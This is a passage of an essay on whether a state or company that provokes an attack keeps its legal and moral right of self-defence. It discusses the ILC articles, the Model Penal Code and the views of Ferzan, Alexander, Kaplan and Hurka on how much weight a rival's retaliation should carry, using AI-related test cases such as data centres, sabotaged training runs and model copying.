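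Article 21 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which covers self-defence, has no exception for a state that contributed to the attack on it. The Commission wrote such exceptions into three other articles, so the lack of one in Article 21 suggests that a state that provoked an attack can still claim self-defence. The inference is not conclusive, because the commentary leaves the extent of self-defence to the UN Charter, though the Charter has no such exception either.

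Article 22, on countermeasures, treats provocation differently. Its commentary quotes a 1930 arbitration on Portugal's claim over Germany's sinking of a ship, the *Cysne*. The tribunal held that reprisals are defensible only if an unlawful act provoked them, and only against "the provoking State".

Under Article 39, a court deciding on money or other reparation must take account of any wilful or negligent act by which the injured state, or a person on whose behalf it claims, contributed to the injury. If a rival unlawfully destroyed a data centre worth $10 billion, and a court attributed a fifth of the loss to the owner state's deliberate provocation, the court might award $8 billion. The attack would still be unlawful, and the owner state would still have had the right to resist it.

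Even this reduction is uncertain, because the International Law Commission was concerned more with carelessness than with provocation. It refers to victims who fail to take due care of their own property or rights. In its example, one state unlawfully detains a ship owned by another, and the captain's negligence causes damage to the ship during the detention. The detaining state may only have to return the ship in its damaged condition. A state that left a valuable data centre undefended to tempt a rival would fit the Commission's description better than one that boasted about its models.

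### Why purpose matters in criminal law

Domestic criminal law is often harder on provokers. In TalksOnLaw's *Forfeiting the Right to Self-Defense*, the American law professor Kimberly Ferzan distinguishes an initial aggressor, who threatens unlawful force, from a provocateur, who provokes someone else into threatening it. For example, a man who repeatedly insults another drinker in a bar is a provocateur. The drinker has no right to hit him, but if he does, the man may have lost some of his right to fight back.

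Section 3.04(2)(b) of the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, denies the use of deadly force to someone who provoked force against himself in the same encounter with the purpose of causing death or serious injury. It doesn't apply to someone who only wanted to annoy the other person, or who insulted him last week. It also doesn't stop a provoker from defending himself with non-deadly force. Some states use broader language. Florida's law, for example, generally denies a claim of self-defence to anyone who initially provokes force against himself, with exceptions such as withdrawing from the fight.

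Because the rule requires purpose, it applies only to people who create a danger in order to have an excuse for killing, not to people whose lawful behaviour makes others violent. Without that requirement, a speaker at a protest might have to choose between staying silent and losing the right to defend his life. If international law had the same rule, a state that built a large computing cluster for civilian use would keep its full right of self-defence, but a state that built one to provoke an attack and so have an excuse for war might not.

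Purpose is much harder to prove for a state than for an individual because, as Green points out, a government has many decision-makers and usually several motives. The American-led intervention in Afghanistan in 2001 was partly meant to prevent more terrorism, but it is hard to deny that it was also punishment. An international version of the Model Penal Code would be hard to apply to a display of AI, because one official might see the display as bait, another as deterrence and a third as advertising for the country's technology companies. Bismarck did describe in his memoirs how he edited the telegram of 1870 to provoke France, but the memoirs appeared 28 years after the war began, and he had reason to exaggerate his cunning.

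The phrase "same encounter" would also be hard to apply to states, because the incidents before a war can go on for years, as they did before the Georgia war, while a bar fight lasts minutes. An attacker could nearly always find some earlier provocation by the victim, and if that were enough to remove the victim's right of self-defence, weak states would be in particular danger.

### When a company provokes or hits back

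International law does not normally treat a company's act as the act of a state, even if it provokes another state. Under the Articles on Responsibility of States, it does so if the company is exercising governmental powers that the law has given it (Article 5), if the company is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or if the state later acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own (Article 11). In 1980 the ICJ held Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the American embassy in Tehran because Iran's leaders had endorsed the students' seizure of the building. A minister who only praises a company's new AI model has not adopted the company's training methods on the state's behalf.

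A state can also be responsible for failing to restrain a company. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government may therefore break the law if it knows that a company's AI agents are shutting down a foreign power grid and does nothing, even if it did not direct them. States disagree about how far this duty applies to cyber operations. The duty applies less clearly to distillation, because the copying company usually violates another company's contract rather than a foreign state's rights.

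Companies have no right of self-defence under the UN Charter, since Article 51 gives that right to states. At the Nuremberg trial of the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, Nazi killing squads, a defence lawyer argued that any citizen could act to protect a nation whose existence was under threat. In the judgment reproduced by the Mazal Library, the judges rejected this argument, saying it would allow an Abyssinian to go to Norway and kill a Norwegian to protect Abyssinia from an assumed aggression. The case was about murder, but the same argument would let an AI company sabotage a foreign rival because it considered the rival's model a danger to its country. A state may still use force to defend companies on its territory from an armed attack.

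Domestic law restricts companies further. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to other people's computers without authorisation, with an exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies but not for private victims. So an AI company that traces stolen data to a foreign server generally may not break in to delete it. The server might even belong to another victim whose machine the thief has taken over.

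Some American politicians want to relax these limits. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have allowed victims to take limited action outside their own networks, but it did not pass. In August 2025 the congressman David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president issue letters of marque, which once authorised private ships to seize enemy vessels, against cybercriminals. The bill would make hacking back legal under American law for the chosen companies. However, a company acting on a president's commission would probably be acting for the United States under Article 5 or 8, so a foreign government could hold Washington responsible for its mistakes.

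Contract and competition law apply when a company cuts off a rival. A supplier that ends access without the notice its contract requires may have to pay damages, even if the rival behaved badly. American competition law generally allows companies to choose their customers, but it can restrict a monopolist that ends a profitable relationship in order to exclude a competitor. In 1985, the Supreme Court upheld a judgment on this basis against a ski company that had stopped offering a joint ticket with its smaller rival. European law is usually stricter with dominant firms. An agreement among several AI developers to cut off the same competitor would carry more legal risk than separate decisions to do so, because it could be an unlawful boycott.

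### The copied model and the bait

The home state of the company that copied a model might have breached its duty under World Trade Organization rules to protect trade secrets. But a model's answers may not be secret if any customer can buy them.

The copying doesn't reduce the home state's right of self-defence, so that state could still defend itself if the victim's government bombed the company's data centre. If that government instead seized the company's property unlawfully, Article 39 might reduce the compensation, because the company's own deliberate act contributed to the dispute. The Commission reasons that a state claiming for a company should not recover more than the company could have recovered itself.

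The state that stages the lawful display also keeps its right of self-defence, even if a leaked memo later proves that it hoped for an attack, though the memo could reduce its compensation. Under a domestic rule like the Model Penal Code's, by contrast, a provoker could lose the right to use deadly force if the memo showed a purpose to kill or seriously injure.

The result could change if the display involved deception. Suppose the state fakes preparations to disable its rival's missiles that night, and the rival strikes first, believing the threat is real. If self-defence requires a real attack to be under way or imminent, the rival's strike is unlawful and the baiting state may resist. If the rival only needs a reasonable and objective basis for believing that an attack is imminent, its strike may be lawful. If so, the baiting state can't claim the right of self-defence it hoped to use.

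## When provoking a response is morally wrong

A state that baits a rival into attacking usually keeps its legal right to fight back, but philosophers disagree about whether it keeps its moral right. They also ask whether the provocation itself was wrong because of the people the rival's reaction would hurt.

### Losing the right to fight back

In a 1999 case, a judge in Washington State imagined a white supremacist who goes to the funeral of a Black civil rights leader and shouts racial insults, but no threats. Enraged mourners rush at him, and he pulls a concealed gun and kills several. Most people would say he may not plead self-defence. Yet the mourners also do wrong, because insults don't justify an attack. Ferzan, in *Provocateurs* (2013), tries to explain how both judgements can be true.

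An ordinary attacker may not fight back because his victim has a right to use force against him. The supremacist gave the mourners no such right. He did not consent to the attack either, since consent would mean giving up his complaint about it, and a provoker wants to keep that complaint as his reason for hitting back. Ferzan's own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who knowingly provokes another creates a risk that the other will attack him.
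2. If he had no good enough reason to create that risk, he cannot complain when the attack comes.
3. Someone who cannot complain of an attack has no right to fight it off.
4. The provocation does not justify the attack, so the attacker still does wrong.

A person who provokes an attack loses the right to fight back, even though the attack is also wrong. He loses that right only against the person he provoked, and only for the kind of attack he foresaw.

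In the 1974 film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson plays a man who poses as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can shoot them. The character could reply to Ferzan that he had a good reason to create the risk, because he planned to kill only in justified self-defence. People may sometimes put themselves in a position where an act that would otherwise be wrong is permitted, as when someone becomes an ambulance driver because she wants to speed through red lights. Ferzan answers that Bronson's character is usurping the state's role as judge and executioner. She compares him to police who entrap suspects, because he gives people a test they might never have faced and then punishes them for failing it.

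Ferzan limits this answer to places with a reasonably well-functioning state. There is no world government, so a state that baits an aggressive rival could argue it is not usurping anyone's role. That would weaken the charge of vigilantism, but the state would still need a good reason for provoking an attack it could have tried to deter.

### Does provocation need its own kind of forfeiture?

Forfeiture is the loss of a right through one's own conduct. Some philosophers object that Ferzan's separate kind of forfeiture for provokers is unnecessary and has bad results. Suppose a woman insults a man's mother, knowing that he may try to kill her. On Ferzan's account, she may not defend herself if he tries. If she had punched him instead, she would have lost only the right to resist a proportionate response, so she could have defended herself against a knife. She therefore loses more protection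 by insulting him than by punching him, though punching him is usually the graver wrong. The account also favours people who underestimate others' anger. Someone who shouts something vile and expects only a shove keeps the right to resist anything worse.

These critics explain both cases by responsibility for an unjust threat. A provoker resembles someone who keeps refilling the glass of a friend who turns violent when drunk. The friend is to blame for his violence, and the person who poured the drinks is also to blame, though less so. On this view, provokers lose their rights only in proportion to their contribution. They must hold back more than an innocent victim would have to, but they don't have to submit.

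One way to measure a provoker's contribution to an attack is by how much the provocation increased the other party's readiness to attack. If a state's act raises the chance of a rival's attack from 20 to 30 per cent, the state bears about a tenth of the responsibility; if it raises the chance from 5 to 85 per cent, the state bears about four-fifths. The state never bears all the responsibility as long as the rival could have chosen otherwise.

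This account avoids the odd result about insults and punches, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can measure a rival's readiness to attack that exactly, and a state can't partly shoot down a missile. When a harm can't be divided, the critics say the provoker may defend itself if it would otherwise suffer more wrongful harm than its defence would inflict.

The legal theorist Larry Alexander thinks the provoker keeps the full right to defend himself, and Kaplan agrees in *Nonviolent Protesters and Provocations to Violence* (2022). Alexander judges the provocation and the defence separately. The provoker may deserve blame or punishment for the provocation, but a bystander could rightly protect him from the attacker, who is doing something worse, so he may protect himself too. Kaplan also raises a difficulty for Ferzan's view. If the provoker has no complaint about the attack, it is unclear whom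 the attacker wrongs. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* similarly argues that a person who commits a wrong also wrongs whoever wrongfully enabled it.

Of the three views, Alexander's is the closest to international law and seems the most plausible for violent attacks. On his view, the supremacist is to blame for what he did at the funeral, but he doesn't have to let the mourners kill him. He would have no excuse for shooting several people if he could have escaped by firing into the air.

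### Intending, foreseeing and failing to ask

A state that builds a giant AI cluster may want its rival to attack. It may instead want only the computing power, but know that an attack is likely and build anyway. Or it may not have considered how the rival would react.

The Model Penal Code requires purpose, but Ferzan thinks it should be enough that the provoker knew of the risk and ignored it. A man who blasts a horn next to a dog he knows hates loud noises has no complaint if it bites him, even if he only wanted to get a friend's attention. But she does not think carelessness is enough. Someone who uses a racial slur without knowing what it means may still defend himself if a listener attacks him.

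Applying this exception for carelessness to governments would reward them for not asking how a rival might respond. A government that is about to ruin a rival's training run has analysts whose job is to predict the response. If it doesn't consult them because it would rather not know, it is consciously ignoring a risk. Carelessness can also make an act wrong even if the state keeps its right of self-defence. Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) distinguishes judging an act by its actual effects from judging it by the effects that were likely on the evidence available at the time. A government that ignored a clear warning fails the second test, even if the rival doesn't respond.

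Knowing that others may respond violently does not always make an act wrong. Kaplan imagines a colonial government that unjustly keeps people from a resource they need. The people march to get it, expecting the police to attack them, and they neither disperse nor hit back. The political theorist Michael Gross would call the march a provocation because the marchers could reasonably foresee the violence. Kaplan objects that, by that standard, a student who goes to school after a bully threatens to beat her would be provoking the beating.

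He uses the word "provocateur" only for someone who knowingly creates an unjustified risk of violence. The marchers are not provocateurs in this sense if the injustice is serious enough, the likely benefits outweigh the likely harm, and everyone who takes part knows and accepts the danger.

Kaplan would say the same even if the organisers hoped for a violent response that they could publicise. In 1930 a newspaper report of police beatings at Dharasana, where Gandhi had organised a march, helped turn world opinion against British rule in India. Kaplan compares such organisers to an undercover officer who poses as a drug dealer and waits for buyers, giving people an opportunity to do what they would probably have done anyway. But an officer who offers a poor or mentally ill person a large sum to commit a crime creates the crime. The colonial police could have arrested the marchers with moderate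 force, waited or given way, so the beatings showed a brutality that already existed.

### When the people at risk did not choose it

Kaplan's marchers are volunteers, and he forbids organisers to force anyone to join. A state can't meet that condition, because if it provokes a cyberattack on its power grid, the blackout will affect children, people who voted against the government, and perhaps a neighbouring country that uses the same grid. Winning an election may authorise a government to take some risks on behalf of its own citizens, but not on behalf of foreigners. A company's executives may accept the risk that their conduct will bring sanctions, but its customers usually don't know about it.

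Governments could do very little if they needed consent from everyone they put at risk. But without that consent, they cannot justify an act by saying that those people accepted the risk. The act has to be important enough to justify the risk, and the government should reduce that risk where it can.

The people at risk also keep their own right to protection. Ferzan gives the example of Iago, who provokes Othello into killing Desdemona. Iago would have a duty to stop the killing if he could, because Desdemona provoked nobody. Likewise, a government that provokes a rival into firing missiles at a city must try to shoot them down. So even on Ferzan's account, a provoking state loses much less of its right to defend itself than a lone provoker does. At most it might have to let the rival destroy an empty data centre, or refrain from hitting back once its people are safe.

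### How much a rival's reaction should count

Ethicists use a broader test of proportionality than the legal ones. Under it, an act of war is wrong if the relevant harm it does is excessive compared with the relevant good. Hurka argues that only goods connected with the war's just aims count. Ending a recession doesn't help justify a war, because economic benefits can't justify killing, though economic damage does count against a war. By the same reasoning, a state whose sabotage of a rival's AI project risks lives may count the danger it averts but not the profits of its own AI companies.

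Retaliation is a mediated harm, meaning that it reaches its victims through another party's free choice. Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, attributes to the philosopher Jeff McMahan the view that such harm has full weight, and thinks this view is too strict. The defeat of Nazi Germany may have caused more harm than it averted, so the war against Hitler could turn out to be disproportionate if the Allies had to count everything the Germans did in resisting them.

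On the opposite view, mediated harm (harm you lead someone else to cause) has no weight when the other party acts wrongly. In Bazargan's example, you can save ten people either by killing one innocent person or by doing something that leads somebody else to kill a million. On this view you would have to choose the second option, because the million deaths don't count against you. Hurka's example is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. On this view, NATO would have done nothing wrong by going to war over the invasion, even knowing that the Soviet Union would respond with nuclear weapons.

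One compromise gives mediated harm less weight, but its supporters must decide when the discount applies. Hurka considers a version that discounts harm to people who brought it on themselves, such as suicide bombers, and harm that the other party's choice merely made worse, as when a government doesn't repair waterworks that an enemy has bombed. This version gives full weight to harm from a new process that the other party starts, such as a hypothetical Soviet nuclear attack in 1968. Most retaliation is of this kind, so someone could accept this version and still give most retaliation full weight. Hurka does not settle on any of these views.

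Bazargan generally accepts a discount, but not when the actor has a special duty to protect the victims. Suppose the police can stop a serial killer only by arming and freeing a less prolific one who hates him. The police must not discount the murders the second killer then commits, because preventing murder is their job. Bazargan argues that an army occupying a foreign country has a similar duty to the people it governs, and that a promise can create one too. A government should therefore give full weight to retaliation against its own citizens, even if it discounts retaliation elsewhere. A cloud company that has promised to keep its customers' data safe should give full weight to any hack of that data it provokes.

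People who face a massacre seem to have more freedom to ignore others' reactions. Suppose they could overthrow their government with little harm, but a frightened dictator in a neighbouring country would respond by killing even more of his own citizens. It is hard to believe that they must let themselves be killed. Some philosophers conclude that the rebels may disregard the dictator's killings when judging whether to revolt. They then ask why foreign rescuers should have to count those killings, if the rescuers would only be doing what the rebels could rightly do for themselves.

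The rebels face murder now and have no other way out. A state that fears what a rival's AI might do in three years can still negotiate, strengthen its defences or learn more about the project. So a state that wants to sabotage the project has a weaker claim to the same freedom, even if it says its survival is at stake.

### The effect of the weight and the forecast

Suppose an act brings 25 of benefit and 10 of direct harm. It also adds a 0.3 chance of retaliation that would do 100 of harm. If w is the weight given to mediated harm and p is the added chance of retaliation, the total cost is

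10 + w × p × 100

At full weight, the cost is 10 + 30 = 40, which exceeds the benefit of 25, so the act is disproportionate. At a weight of 0.5, the cost is 10 + 15 = 25, which equals the benefit. At zero weight, the cost is 10, well below the benefit, so the act is proportionate. The table shows how the cost changes with the forecast.

| Weight of mediated harm | Cost if p = 0.15 | Cost if p = 0.3 | Cost if p = 0.6 |
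|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 25 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Doubling the estimated probability of retaliation has the same effect on a moral judgment as doubling the weight given to the harm from retaliation. Someone who gives that harm full weight and puts its probability at 0.15 counts it as heavily against the act as someone who gives it half weight and puts its probability at 0.3. Competent forecasters can easily disagree by a factor of two about such an unusual event, so two ministers who argue about whether an act is right may agree about ethics and differ only about what the rival will do.

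Better forecasts can't settle every disagreement. Someone who gives retaliation no weight will approve of the act even if retaliation is certain.

An act can also fail because an alternative is better. Hurka's test compares a war with other ways of pursuing the same aims, such as diplomacy. Suppose a milder act would bring 15 units of benefit and 5 of harm, with no risk of retaliation, for a net gain of 10. If harm from retaliation counts at half weight and the forecast probability of retaliation is 0.3, the original act has a net gain of zero, so the state should choose the milder one. If that harm counts at zero weight, the original act has a net gain of 15 and looks better.

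### Does counting retaliation reward threats?

If harm from retaliation counts, a rival can apparently make another state's action wrong by threatening to overreact. Suppose a government plans an export rule with the same benefit and direct harm as above and a 0.15 chance of retaliation. With retaliation counted at full weight, the expected harm is 25, so the rule is just barely proportionate. Its rival then vows to retaliate with 400 units of harm instead of 100. If the chance of retaliation stays at 0.15, the expected harm rises to 10 + 60 = 70 and the rule becomes disproportionate, though nothing in the rule has changed.

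Ferzan discusses a bully who tells a woman he will shoot her if she leaves her house. She may leave anyway and defend herself if he attacks, since otherwise he could limit her freedom just by threatening her. It seems unfair to deny a government the same freedom.

The reply is that retaliation harms its victims whoever is to blame. If a rival cuts the power to a hospital, the patients who die lose as much as if the government had cut it. The woman mainly risks her own life, while the government risks other people's. If the government holds back, it does so for the patients' sake. The rival gains no right to the concession and still does wrong by making the threat.

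The calculation can also account for part of the objection. Extreme threats are often hard to believe. If the chance that the rival would carry out a threat to do 400 of harm is only 0.03, the expected harm is 12 and the total is 22, which is below the benefit of 25, so the rule passes again. Giving in is also harmful because, as Hurka notes, concessions to an aggressor encourage more aggression. The benefits of resisting therefore include preventing that aggression. If the threat is credible and giving in would lead to another 50 of harm from later threats, the benefit of the rule rises from 25 to 75, which is more than the total of 70 on the other side. However, a government can easily exaggerate this benefit, because nobody can observe the threats that resistance prevented.

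Giving mediated harm less weight doesn't solve the problem. If it counts half as much, the rival only has to threaten twice as much harm to have the same effect.

Some threats are so grave that even a victim of aggression has to take them into account. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan argues that Ukraine must pay the closest attention to the risk of nuclear escalation, and that this risk may make it wrong for Ukraine to pursue all of its just goals. If he is right, an aggressor can sometimes gain something it doesn't deserve by making a nuclear threat. That is a bad result, but rejecting it would imply that the possible victims of a nuclear war don't matter enough to affect the decision.

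### When the rival's response is justified

The argument for discounting mediated harm is that another party who wrongly chooses to cause the harm takes on part of the responsibility. This argument doesn't apply if the rival's response is justified. Suppose a state's hackers are damaging a rival's water system, and the rival disables the servers the hackers are using. The rival had a right to do this, so the hackers' state can't shift any blame to it. If the shutdown also harms businesses that use the servers, that harm should count in full against the original attack.

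Judging a provocation by the response it draws risks circular reasoning. Whether the response is justified depends partly on whether the provocation was wrong, which may in turn depend on how much weight the response is given. One way to avoid this is to ask first whether the act wrongs the rival regardless of what the rival does next, as damaging its water system does and building a better AI model does not.

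Many responses are partly justified. Suppose a rival would be justified in disabling servers, which does 20 units of harm, but is expected to black out a city as well, bringing the total to 100. The justified 20 should count in full and the other 80 perhaps at half weight, for a weighted harm of 60. In the earlier example, with a 0.3 chance of retaliation, the weighted total is 10 + (0.3 × 60) = 28. The act broke even when the whole response had half weight, so its harms now outweigh its benefits.

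A rival may also attack out of a reasonable but mistaken fear. Such an attack is less blameworthy than one made from greed, so more of the responsibility stays with the provoker. A state in a security dilemma therefore has more reason to reassure its rival, though it doesn't have to give up its defence.

### Judging the five test cases

If the state with the giant cluster intends it for civilian use, building it wrongs nobody. Ferzan, her critics and Alexander would all say that the state keeps its full right of self-defence if the benefits justify the risk. They disagree only if the risk is unjustified, for example because the state could get the same benefits from smaller, less alarming sites. Views of mediated harm that give the rival's reaction any weight imply that the state should take easy steps to reduce the danger, such as inviting inspectors. Views that give it no weight imply that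 the state may ignore the danger, which is a serious weakness.

The state that secretly sabotages a training run directly harms its rival, so it is an attacker as well as a provoker. All the accounts agree that it may not resist a measured response unless it can justify the sabotage by a grave danger that it had no milder way to stop. They also agree that it may protect its people from missiles. In judging the sabotage, it should give full weight to any justified response and to any harm to its own citizens. The accounts disagree about how much weight to give excessive retaliation against foreigners, which could decide a close case. If the sabotage was necessary to prevent a catastrophe, the rival's retaliation may be unjustified, and more of it could be given less than full weight.

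The company that copied a model broke its agreement with the other company, so the copying was wrong on any theory unless the copier had some unusual justification. It would be fair for the other company to close the copier's accounts in response. The theories differ over how much to blame the copier if governments respond with tariffs that hurt unrelated businesses. If that harm counts in full, the copier shares responsibility for whatever the tariffs add to the expected harm, but a single company may raise the chance of a trade war very little. Its managers would have trouble claiming now that they couldn't foresee such a dispute, as they might have before 2026.

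When an army runs its targeting system on servers in another country, the banks and shops that share them have not agreed to become part of a war. If the army is fighting an unjust war and the enemy's strike on the servers is justified, the army should give full weight to the harm to civilians. If the army is defending its country against aggression, the strike may be wrongful, and the theories disagree about how much the army may discount the harm for that reason. The host government can't discount it, because it has a special duty to its own people. Nor can the cloud company, if it promised its customers security. If the army could use separate servers at little cost, it should do so under every theory except the one that ignores wrongful reactions altogether.

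The theories disagree most about a state that stages a lawful display to bait another state into attacking. Ferzan would probably deny it the right to fight back, except to protect people who had no part in the plan. Her critics would reduce that right according to how much the bait contributed to the attack. Alexander would leave the right intact but blame the state for the baiting. The state has a weaker case if it faked preparations for an imminent attack. Kaplan cites McMahan's view that someone responsible for making others reasonably believe he is an unjust threat can't complain if they use proportionate force to stop him.

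The trap is easier to judge, because the state wants an excuse to hit back, and an excuse is not a good that can justify endangering people. Kaplan's defence of the marchers doesn't justify the trap, because the state's citizens never agreed to be put at risk. The display is permissible only if the harm from the rival's wrongful reaction is ignored entirely, which leaves only the direct harm of a lawful display, and that is almost none. Kaplan allows even culpable provokers to publicise an excessive response, so the state could broadcast pictures of the rival's attack, but that permission would not justify a bombing campaign.
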